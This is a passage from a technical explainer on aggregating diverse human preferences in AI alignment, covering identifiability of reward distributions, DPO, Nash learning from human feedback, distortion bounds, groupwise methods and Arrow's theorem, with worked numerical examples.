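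This seems to contradict Shirali and colleagues, but the extra assumptions make the difference. Suppose the features are warmth and detail, and two populations have these weights:

| | Half the people (warmth, detail) | The other half | Average weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.98) | 0.3 |
| Population B | (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 |

If two replies differ only in warmth, half of each population chooses the warmer one. If one reply has 1 more unit of warmth but 1 less of detail, half of population A chooses it, because they value the added warmth at 0.8 and the lost detail at 0.6. Nobody in population B chooses it. People's willingness to give up detail for warmth shows how much they care about warmth.

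In general, let $q$ be the difference in features between two responses, pointing in a random direction and with length 1. Count $q$ if the person prefers the first response and zero otherwise. The average over people and directions is then proportional to the average weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q\,\mathbf{1}\{w^\top q \ge 0\}\big] = c_d\,\mathbb{E}[w], \qquad c_d \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

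The signal gets weaker as the number of features $d$ grows. With 4,096 features, $c_d$ is about 0.006, so a good estimate would take very many answers.

The assumption that everyone's weights have the same length is also strong, because it means everyone cares equally overall. Multiplying one group's weights by ten wouldn't change any of its answers, but it would change the population's average. The model therefore gets its common scale from this assumption rather than from the comparisons.

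Linear utilities can also help under the Bradley-Terry model, because its curve is almost straight near 50%. Suppose a developer could make two replies that differ in the same way as the originals but only a tenth as much. In the case where a minority strongly prefers warmth, the preferences would shrink to 0.4 and 0.1, and the warmer reply would win 51.5% of comparisons instead of 50%. Putting that figure two standard errors above 50% would take more than 4,000 labels, and the method would also require everyone's preferences to shrink in exact proportion.

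In Ge and colleagues' model, one comparison per person still doesn't identify inequality, but two do. Suppose one population disagrees only about detail, with half wanting more and half wanting less, and another disagrees only about warmth in the same way. Any single question splits either population 50/50. Now suppose we ask each person whether they would like a reply with more detail and more warmth, and whether they would like one with more detail and less warmth. People who care only about detail give the same answer to both, while people who care only about warmth give opposite answers. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person, over all possible directions, identify the whole distribution of weights.

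A single graded question, such as whether someone strongly prefers one response, can do the same for almost every threshold of "strongly". But everyone has to use the same threshold, and developers must control both the size and the direction of the difference between responses.

Halpern and colleagues say that identifying the distribution lets a developer optimise any welfare function. That claim also depends on the model's convention that everyone gets zero utility from a response whose features are all zero. Without this convention, comparisons couldn't show who is worst off, as in the max-min case.

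### Choosing the best of three

Asking people to choose the best of three replies would separate the two populations described earlier, which have identical pairwise shares. It can also reveal whether people are divided at all. Suppose warm, plain and blunt replies score 1, 0 and −1 on warmth. Compare an indifferent population with one in which half the people give warmth a weight of 2 and the other half give it −2. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations. But when people choose the best of the three, a third of the indifferent population picks the plain reply, compared with 12% of the divided one. If the weights are 1 and −1, the figure is 24%, so the plain reply's share also shows how strong the division is.

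Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics by Fox and colleagues, which shows that one choice among three or more responses per person can identify the whole distribution of weights. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that people choose according to the extension of Bradley-Terry to several options. There are three further conditions:

- Extreme preferences must be rare enough for the distribution's moments (its average, its variance and so on) to determine it.
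- The features of each response must vary freely over a region that includes zero.
- People's preferences must be independent of the prompts and responses they see.

The last condition would probably fail on a site where users write their own prompts, because people who ask for legal advice may have different preferences than people who ask for poems.

They tested the idea with three simulated personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each simulated user made one choice between phrases. They then used an algorithm meant to identify the personalities and train a model for each. The table shows how often the best model for each personality correctly predicted its choices.

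| Training data | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two, one shared model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Choices between two, types inferred | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three, types inferred | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choosing among three options helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but slightly lowered accuracy for the third. All three results were well below what the researchers achieved with known types and plenty of data. Even a distribution that is identifiable in principle can be hard to learn from a realistic dataset.

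Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming known features. They want to learn whether people who like one response also tend to like another, which would help predict a user's later choices from earlier ones. They assume that the responses' utilities follow a joint normal distribution across choices. With three or more responses, infinitely many such distributions fit any set of pairwise win rates, but data on which of three responses people pick as best identify the averages and correlations, apart from the overall scale and anything added equally to all of a person's utilities.

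Assuming a normal distribution removes much of the original difficulty. Normal distributions are symmetric, so a 50% win rate always means that two responses have equal average utility. The assumption excludes populations with a minority that has strong preferences on one side, before anyone collects data.

### Timing the answer

People often decide faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that response times often correlate with the strength of preference that a model infers from choices alone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover average reward from one anonymous choice per person.

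They assume a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions. Evidence for the two options accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the preferred one at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in utility. The person decides when the walk reaches $b$ or $-b$, so a larger $b$ means a more cautious person. The chance of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model. The average decision time is $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$, which falls as the preference gets stronger.

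With $b = 0.5$, the choice probabilities match those in the first table. In the indifferent population, people take equally long on average whichever reply they choose. When a minority strongly prefers warmth, people who choose the warm reply take about 30% less time on average than those who choose the blunt one. The pattern reverses when a minority strongly prefers bluntness. One timed choice per person is therefore enough to distinguish the three populations.

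Echenique and colleagues turn this into an estimate by counting each choice as +1 or −1, multiplying it by a weight that depends on the response time, and averaging the results. If $b$ is known, the estimate is correct on average for any distribution of preferences. If $b$ is unknown, they first estimate it from the response times. The final estimate still approaches the true average as data accumulate, as long as preferences aren't too extreme.

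The method needs everyone to have the same $b$. Otherwise, a cautious person with a strong preference can look like a hasty person with a weak one. Reading time is also a problem for chatbots, because two long replies may take minutes to read, and that time is weak evidence of preference. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

In their test with real people, 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They estimated the relative importance of money and delay from samples of up to 5,000 anonymous choices and compared the result with an average of models fitted to each participant. With the largest samples, the estimate using response times pointed about 3.6 degrees away from that average, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit pointed about 6.5 degrees away. The improvement was small because the ordinary method was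 already close. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, so nobody can yet apply the method to them.

### Linking labels to people

The most direct remedy is to record who made each comparison and collect many from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if a person's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, their choice probabilities on $d$ sufficiently different pairs determine all their weights. Each probability $p$ gives the difference in reward between the two options, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and these differences form a system of linear equations in the weights.

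One answer per pair doesn't reveal a probability, though, so in practice a person must answer many more than $d$ questions. This is impractical with thousands of features, which is why the personalised models described earlier use only a few basis scores.

Even unlimited linked labels can't show whether someone has strong preferences or chooses reliably, so averaging people's rewards still requires the earlier assumption that everyone has the same choice sharpness. Response times could in principle distinguish the two if the drift-diffusion model is right.

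### Why direct training wastes disagreement

Even if developers know each annotator's type, they may have to discard most of the data if they want to skip the reward model. Many developers do skip it, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method relies on the earlier result that the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\lambda}$, so any policy implies a difference in reward between two responses:

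$$h(y_1,y_2) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

DPO puts $h$ into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on comparisons. With a mixed population it has the same flaw as an ordinary reward model, because it ranks responses by Borda score.

Shirali and colleagues ask whether a better loss could find the policy that maximises average reward. They assume that all user types are equally common and that one person of each type labels every pair. There is such a loss, and it uses only the pairs on which every type agrees. If $\Delta_u$ is the amount by which type $u$ prefers the first response, then

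$$\frac{P(\text{all choose the first})}{P(\text{all choose the second})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

The exponent is the number of types multiplied by the average preference, which is exactly what the developer wants to know.

Suppose one type prefers the warm reply by 4 and three other types prefer the blunt one by 1. The warm reply's average is 0.25 higher, but it wins only 45% of individual comparisons, so ordinary training favours the blunt reply. When all four types agree, they choose the warm reply 73% of the time, so unanimous comparisons correctly favour it. But the types agree only 2.6% of the time, so the developer has to collect about 150 labels for each usable comparison.

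They also prove that using a different direct loss can't avoid this waste. With more than three types and Bradley-Terry choices, any direct loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models give the responses. When types disagree, the probability of a pattern of votes depends on each type's preferences, but $h$ contains only one number for the whole population.

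Their language-model experiment doesn't show the cost of this waste, because its labels were simulated. In the earlier test with simulated preferences over length, they drew new labels from the three types for each pair until all three agreed. Trained on these labels, the policy's implied ranking matched the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. Real annotators would have to be paid for all the discarded labels.

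Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores, and using the average to relabel the dataset. Any direct method can then train on the new labels. Each reward model learns from all of its type's choices, including those that other types disagree with. The method requires more training, and more memory to store the models. It also assumes that developers can identify the types and learn each one's reward accurately, which is impossible if the labels are anonymous.

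### Where the extra detail comes from

A more elaborate model trained on anonymous single comparisons can give a detailed answer, but the detail comes from its assumptions. For the three populations at the start, a model that assumes normally distributed preferences will rate the warm and blunt replies as equally good on average. A model with two types of people can fit the same 50% with a minority with strong preferences on either side, and the fit it reaches may depend on its random starting point. An ensemble of two equally weighted rewards, one favouring each reply, is perfectly calibrated for this pair in all three populations.

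Testing these models on more anonymous comparisons wouldn't show which is right, because they all predict 50%. More training data would only make the developer more confident in whichever answer their assumptions imply. Assumptions about features are easier to check because they connect different pairs of responses, so their predictions about new pairs can turn out to be wrong.

This problem affects some of the methods described earlier more than others. Distributional preference learning uses anonymous comparisons, so its estimate of the spread depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution. Pairwise calibration uses several people's labels for each pair, which gives a better estimate of how people split but no information about why they disagree. MaxMin-RLHF, variational preference learning and weighted-sum models use several labels from each person, which provide evidence about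 how that person's preferences are related.

Keeping that evidence can take little extra work. InstructGPT's contractors labelled roughly 800 prompts each for its reward model, so a developer with a similar workforce could link hundreds of judgements to each person by keeping their identifiers. But a workforce of about 40 people could leave out a minority entirely, as a small ensemble could.

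## How much average satisfaction must any method lose?

Anonymous comparisons can't show exactly which response people value most on average, but a method can still guarantee some fraction of the highest achievable average satisfaction. Nash learning from human feedback, the earlier example of a method without a scalar reward, has the strongest guarantee so far.

### When majorities go round in a circle

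Suppose three people rank a warm, a blunt and a funny reply to the nervous presenter.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | warm | blunt | funny |
| Person 2 | blunt | funny | warm |
| Person 3 | funny | warm | blunt |

Two of the three people prefer warm to blunt, two prefer blunt to funny, and two prefer funny to warm. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

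No scalar reward can reproduce these votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of two thirds requires a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69. The warm reply would have to score 0.69 above the blunt one, the blunt one 0.69 above the funny one, and the funny one 0.69 above the warm one. The warm reply would then have to score 2.08 above itself, which is impossible. If developers sample the three replies equally often, the best fit gives them all the same score. If 80% of the sampled replies are warm and the rest are split evenly, the funny reply gets the highest score, because it usually beats the warm one.

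The gaps can be inconsistent even without a cycle. In the earlier example of three responses and two types of user, response 2 beats both of the others by majority, but the gaps implied by the three win rates sum to −0.23 instead of zero, so a single reward can't fit all three comparisons.

It isn't clear how often majority preferences form cycles over real chatbot responses. They can't if replies differ in only one quality, such as how blunt or warm they are, and everyone prefers whichever reply is closer to their own ideal. Cycles can form only when replies differ in at least two qualities that people trade off differently.

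### What a scalar reward gives up

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's error into two parts. A reward model first turns each response into a list of numbers, the representation, and then computes a score from it. If $\bar p$ is the true share of people preferring one response to another, $\tilde p$ is that share averaged over all pairs with the same representations, and $\hat p$ is the reward model's prediction, then

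$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]$$

The first term is the information lost by treating different responses as the same. The second is the loss from forcing the remaining information into one set of scores.

Suppose the representation can't distinguish the warm reply from the funny one. The warm reply beats the blunt one two thirds of the time and the funny reply beats it one third of the time, so the average is 50%. Equal scores fit that average perfectly, and all the error is in the first term. If the representation distinguishes all three replies, the first term is zero, but all the error is in the second term because no scores can fit the cycle. The total error is about 0.057 for each comparison of two different replies in both cases.

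Dong, Yu and Poupart prove that, as the representation becomes more detailed, their lower bound on the first term can't rise and their lower bound on the second can't fall. They conclude that an intermediate level of detail can be better than either extreme, and report that this often happened on three real preference datasets. But a more detailed model can represent anything a simpler one can, so with unlimited data and perfect training its lowest possible loss can't be higher. An optimum in between must have another cause, such as limited data or their limit on how confident the reward model's predictions can be. Their result is more useful for explaining why a larger reward model can't remove a cycle.

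### Maximal lotteries

When majorities form a cycle, any single winner loses to something. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the responses that doesn't lose, on average, to any alternative. Let the margin be

$$M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$$

A lottery $p$ is maximal if $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[M(y,z)] \ge 0$ for every response $z$. For the three people above, the maximal lottery picks each response with probability 1/3.

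The probabilities needn't be equal. Suppose warm beats blunt by 55% to 45%, blunt beats funny by 60% to 40%, and funny beats warm by 65% to 35%. The maximal lottery gives the warm reply 33% of the time, the blunt reply 50% and the funny reply 17%. Each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The blunt reply is the most common because funny's win over warm has the largest margin, and blunt beats funny.

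The maximal lottery depends only on the win rates, so it doesn't matter how often developers sampled each pair, as long as they have enough data on all of them. In the earlier example, the fitted reward favoured response 1 or response 2 depending on how often response 3 appeared. The maximal lottery always picks response 2 in that example, because it beats both others. Halpern and colleagues add that an exact duplicate of a response doesn't change the result, but a near-duplicate can, however close it is to the original.

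When one response beats all the others by majority, the lottery picks it every time. It would always give blue to the five people choosing a colour, although two of them rank blue last. If seven people prefer the warm reply and three prefer the blunt one, nobody would get the blunt reply. Like RLHF, the lottery also picks the medium summary, even though that summary has a low average reward. Dropping the scalar reward doesn't recover information about how much people care or protect minorities.

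*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a different rule that gives groups influence in proportion to their size. A developer can then adjust how far the policy moves from proportional shares towards the majority winner. In the presentation example, a fully proportional policy would give the blunt reply 30% of the time and reduce average satisfaction by the same amount as the random sampling described earlier.

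### A game between two policies

Language models can't list every possible response and solve for a lottery. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to policies. Developers train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. One policy, π, then plays against another, π′, and the aim is to find

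$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \Big\{ P(\pi \succ \pi') - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the solution, a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing. In practice, the model approaches this point through self-play, training against responses from its own earlier versions.

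Suppose 70% of people prefer the warm reply and the starting model is equally likely to give either. Switching from the blunt reply to the warm one raises the win rate by 0.2 whichever reply the opponent gives, so at equilibrium Nash learning gives the warm reply with probability $\sigma(0.2/\lambda)$. That is 55% at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 0.1, compared with 70% and 99.98% under RLHF. At λ = 0.01 it is essentially 100%. Nash learning favours the majority's reply less strongly than RLHF at the same λ because a win rate can't exceed 1, but preference collapse still occurs if the penalty is weak enough.

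### The loss that no method can avoid

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use distortion to measure how much average utility a method loses. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that each person's utility for a response is between 0 and 1, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The model multiplies differences in utility by a factor β, which sets how sharply choices depend on those differences and is assumed to be the same for everyone.

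They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited data.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | D(β) | Share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 43% |
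| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 20% |

The worst-case loss of average satisfaction grows as annotators become more reliable (higher β). When β is low, people often choose the response they like less, but they do so less often when they care more, so the win rates contain information about how strong their preferences are. When β is high, people almost always choose the response they prefer, even when the preference is slight, so the win rates contain little of that information.

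The proof uses a population whose choices don't reveal that one response is valuable, as with the strong minorities in the previous section. Take β = 5 and 100 possible responses. About 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. The remaining 80% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. When the special response is compared with any other, the minority picks it 99% of the time and everyone else picks it 38% of the time, which averages to 50%. Every other pair also splits 50/50.

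The data would therefore look the same whichever response was special, so a method can only guess which one it is. The special response has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080. Guessing gives 0.081, so the best achievable average utility is 2.45 times as high. As the number of responses grows and the majority's utility shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches 2.53.

If each person answers several questions, a method could in principle find the special response by looking for people who repeatedly choose it. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method that never gives more than an equal share of probability to a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. These methods include RLHF and Nash learning when neither has a KL constraint.

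These ratios depend on what counts as zero utility, which can't be determined from comparisons. For example, if every response had a utility of at least 0.5 for everyone, no policy could lose more than half the best achievable welfare. The analysis also considers one prompt at a time, so it leaves out errors from generalising between prompts.

### Why Nash learning reaches the limit

Nash learning has a distortion of at most D(β), so no other method can have a better worst-case guarantee from one comparison per person. The argument starts from the equilibrium, where the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy its opponent could have used, including the unknown policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average welfare. If any of these policies beat the Nash policy more than half the time, the opponent would have used it.

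The next step turns win rates into utilities. Because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as two utilities move apart, utilities between 0 and 1 satisfy

$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{4}\,u(y) - \big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,u(z)$$

At β = 5 the two coefficients are 1.25 and 0.493. When $y$ comes from the Nash policy and $z$ from $\pi^*$, the left-hand side averaged over people and responses is at least zero, so 1.25 times the Nash policy's welfare is at least 0.493 times the best welfare. The best welfare is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53, times the Nash policy's.

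This argument still works if both policies must stay within some KL distance of the starting model, as long as the benchmark is the best policy within that distance. It also doesn't depend on how developers sampled the preference comparisons.

### Can RLHF do much worse?

Without a KL constraint, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion in this case is higher than D(β) but no higher than D(β)². At β = 5, they bound it between about 3.5 and 6.4, compared with 2.53 for Nash learning.

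They show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when there is a KL constraint. The following example is based on their construction, with β = 5.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97.5% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 2.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| Chance of beating reply 3 | 3.0% | 3.1% | – |

Suppose reply 3 makes up 99.9% of the responses in the comparison data, but the starting model almost never produces it and gives replies 1 and 2 equally often. The KL constraint then keeps reply 3 rare, so training mostly shifts probability between replies 1 and 2. The fitted rewards for those two replies come almost entirely from comparisons with reply 3, which both usually lose. A few people love reply 2, so it loses slightly less often and gets the higher reward.

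RLHF therefore trains the model to give reply 2 almost every time, for an average utility of about 0.025, which is 7.8 times lower than the achievable value of about 0.195. At β = 10, a minority of 2 people in 10,000 is enough to produce the same mistake, and average utility is about 500 times lower than it could be. Nash learning avoids this mistake by comparing replies 1 and 2 directly, and at β = 5 reply 1 wins 71% of the time.

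If developers choose the two responses in each pair together rather than drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large at any β. Gölz and colleagues point out that this could affect Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model and shows new and highly ranked models more often. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could give users far less value on average than one ranked below it.

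Nika Haghtalab, an author of the original paper, joined Oko, Ulichney and colleagues in a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model produces. Their version of RLHF also clips the rewards so that extreme scores can't dominate policy training. They show that, in a representative range of KL penalties, its distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $B$ is a limit on the difference between the logarithms of a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. With no mismatch, distortion grows in proportion to $\beta$, as it does for Nash learning.

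The two papers are compatible. In the example above, $B$ would be very large, because reply 3 makes up almost all the data and almost none of the starting model's output. If developers had instead sampled the replies to compare from the starting model, they would mostly have compared replies 1 and 2, and reply 1 would have got the higher reward. Gölz and colleagues had left open this case, where the data match the starting model's output.

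| | Gölz and colleagues | Oko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Used as fitted | Clipped before policy training |
| Compared responses | Can differ greatly from the starting model's | Differ by a limited amount |
| RLHF's worst case | Exponential in β | Proportional to βB |
| With no mismatch | Left open | Proportional to β |

A developer who collects comparisons of the starting model's own responses is close to the favourable case, but one who reuses a dataset of other models' responses may not be. The summary published with *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have different preferences. That conclusion is reasonable for average welfare when the data is well matched. But the result gives growth only "in proportion to β", without specifying the constant, so it doesn't show that RLHF matches Nash learning's 2.53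 at β = 5.

### Does knowing the user help?

All these bounds compare a method with the best fixed policy, meaning one that treats all users the same. If half of users get a utility of 1 from the warm reply and 0 from the blunt one, and the other half the reverse, any fixed policy has an average welfare of 1/2. A policy that uses each user's type to choose the reply they prefer has an average welfare of 1. Its distortion is therefore 0.5, whereas a fixed policy's distortion can't be below 1.

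In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) ask whether a system that knows something about its users can give every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. If each user belongs to only one group, a developer can run Nash learning separately for each group. But when groups overlap, the system still has to give each person one reply. Treating every combination of groups as its own group brings back the earlier shortage of data, because 20 groups can produce more than a million combinations.

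Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback, keeps one lottery over responses for each group, along with a weight. It handles one person at a time:

1. Mix the lotteries of the groups the person belongs to, according to their weights. The result is the current policy for that person.
2. Ask the person to compare two responses. In the better-performing version, one comes from the current policy and the other is chosen at random from the rest.
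3. In each of the person's groups, shift the group's lottery towards the response that won.
4. Increase a group's weight if its lottery had favoured the winner over the loser more strongly than the mixture did, and reduce it if the lottery had favoured the winner less.

The final policy averages the policies from all the rounds. Groups have to be chosen in advance, and the system needs data on which groups each user belongs to, both during training and afterwards.

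Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy does well for all the groups at once. If $W_k(\pi)$ is group $k$'s average welfare and $W_k^*$ is the most that any fixed lottery within the KL limit could give that group, then

$$W_k(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{W_k^*}{D(\beta)} - \frac{2\varepsilon_k}{\beta}$$

The error $\varepsilon_k$ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people sampled from the group. It grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding more groups increases it only slightly as long as each is large enough.

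The guarantee covers only the groups that developers name. In the earlier example, where young women and old men got everything, women, men, the young and the old could each have their best fixed lottery even though young men got nothing.

### The coffee test

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on the ratings that 3,369 people gave four coffees in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They treated the ratings as utilities and generated one comparison from each person's ratings, so they could train on the comparisons and check the results against the ratings. The six overlapping groups were everyone and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas.

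The table gives the average distortion for whichever group did worst. A value of 1 means the group did as well as it would under its own best fixed lottery.

| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Same algorithm, with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

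The third row shows that the improvement comes from using the groups rather than from the new algorithm. But serving coffees at random came close to groupwise learning, and did better for the worst-off group than either method that learned one lottery for everybody. Those two methods raised average welfare by serving coffees that some groups disliked, so much of groupwise learning's advantage over Nash learning in the coffee test comes from avoiding that harm. Random choice did much worse with the answers about the sky, partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

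The simulated people in these results always chose the option they rated higher, with ties broken at random. This corresponds to an infinite β, where D(β) is also infinite and the theorem provides no guarantee. At β = 4, where D(β) is 2.07, groupwise learning still did better on the coffee data, at 1.09 compared with 1.27 for Nash learning. However, the samples were too small for the theorem to explain the results. With about 3,000 people, the formula for $\varepsilon_k$ gives 0.85 for the whole population at 95% confidence, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 190,000 people from each group.

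Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data, and included some whose tastes differed from the average. The results show what can happen when groups' preferences differ. A developer who picked groups without such information might see a smaller benefit.

### When groups predict nothing

Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the information about users is unrelated to their preferences, no method can guarantee any group a distortion below the earlier limit, D(β), from one comparison per person. Suppose a system knows only users' eye colour, and the mix of preferences is the same for every colour. It could give blue-eyed users warm replies and brown-eyed users blunt ones, but average welfare would be the same as if it had chosen between the two kinds of reply at random, in proportion to the number of users with each eye colour.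 The policy is therefore no better than a fixed lottery, so the proof with the hidden special response applies again.

Groups whose members largely agree get a much better guarantee. Let $R_k$ be the average utility that group $k$'s members would get from their individual favourites, minus what the group's best fixed lottery gives them. Ignoring sampling error, the method's welfare for the group is at least

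$$W_k^* - \big(D(\beta)-1\big)\,R_k$$

Suppose that β = 5, that members would get 0.80 on average from their own favourites, and that the best fixed lottery gives them 0.78. The group is guaranteed 0.749, a distortion of 1.04 instead of 2.53. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the KL constraint allows the policy to give it every time, $R_k$ is zero and the group loses nothing. In that case, one comparison per person is enough with unlimited data, because developers no longer need to know how much each member cares.

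## What happens when one decision has to serve everyone?

If every user can have a different reply, a system can follow each user's preferences separately, and nobody has to compromise. This works only for outputs that affect nobody except the person who asked for them. Other outputs are shared, such as a public text, an AI agent's action that affects several people, or a limit on what any user may request. For these, someone has to choose a rule for combining people's preferences, however accurately the system models them.

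### Which outputs are private?

The style of a reply usually affects only the person who receives it. If one nervous presenter gets a blunt reply, people who prefer warmth are unaffected, so a personalised reward removes the conflict.

Only part of the medical advice given to one person should depend on that person's preferences. A patient choosing between a longer life and fewer side effects has the best claim to decide how to weigh them, and a personal reward can reflect that choice. But whether two drugs interact is a matter of fact, and the answer shouldn't change because a patient wants to hear that they don't. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes annotators' possible roles as extending the designers' own judgement, providing evidence about facts, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. It recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing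 the appropriate role for each. Annotators who judge a claim about drug interactions are providing evidence, so disagreement among them is a reason to check the claim. Some medical advice also affects other people. Unnecessary antibiotics can encourage resistant bacteria, and advice on whether someone with seizures should drive affects everyone on the road.

Persuasive text written for one user also affects the people who read it. Suppose a user wants a leaflet opposing a housing development. The user gets a utility of 1 from a misleading leaflet and 0.8 from an honest one, while 500 readers each lose 0.01 from being misled. The user's personal reward is higher for the misleading leaflet, but total utility is −4 for the misleading leaflet and 0.8 for the honest one. A more accurate model of the user wouldn't help, because the user's reward doesn't include the readers' losses. The readers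 may also disagree with each other, since some of them oppose the development too.

People who disagree can sometimes split into groups. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dinner party that splits up so that everyone can go to a restaurant they like. Countries or communities could likewise build their own AI systems. But a national government may want one system for all its citizens, and systems with different goals could come into conflict.

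### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn several people's rankings of three or more options into one shared ranking. He proved that no rule meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its result is complete and consistent, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, it ranks A above B.
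- Its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, wherever they put C. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting on each pair fails only the consistency condition, as the cycle among the warm, blunt and funny replies showed. The Borda count, and therefore an ordinary reward model under ideal conditions, always gives a consistent ranking but fails independence. For example, in the earlier colour vote, red beats blue only because green is also an option.

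The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, because majority voting then meets every condition. Developers can also avoid it if they know that people's preferences follow a pattern that rules out cycles. It isn't an obstacle for private replies either, if people care only about their own reply. Each option is then a complete list of who gets which reply, and the list that gives each person their favourite is at least as good for everyone as any other.

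### Can comparable utilities avoid the theorem?

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. A rule that also had everyone's utilities on a common scale could add them up and meet the other conditions. Totals always give a consistent ranking, and the comparison between two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. Suppose the three people whose preferences formed a cycle have to share one reply:

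| | Warm | Blunt | Funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Person 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | **1.9** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total, with person 2's utilities tripled | 1.9 | **3.5** | 2.5 |

The warm reply has the highest total utility, and would still beat the blunt one if the funny one weren't an option. But tripling person 2's utilities makes the blunt reply win, although everyone's ranking stays the same. Comparisons can't show which set of utilities is right, because they don't separate strong preferences from reliable choices.

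Halpern and colleagues say that maximising welfare would be straightforward if developers had these utilities. Repeated questions, choices among three responses and response times reveal more about preferences, but putting different people on a common scale still requires a further assumption. Asking for ratings from 0 to 10 gives developers numbers to add, but one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

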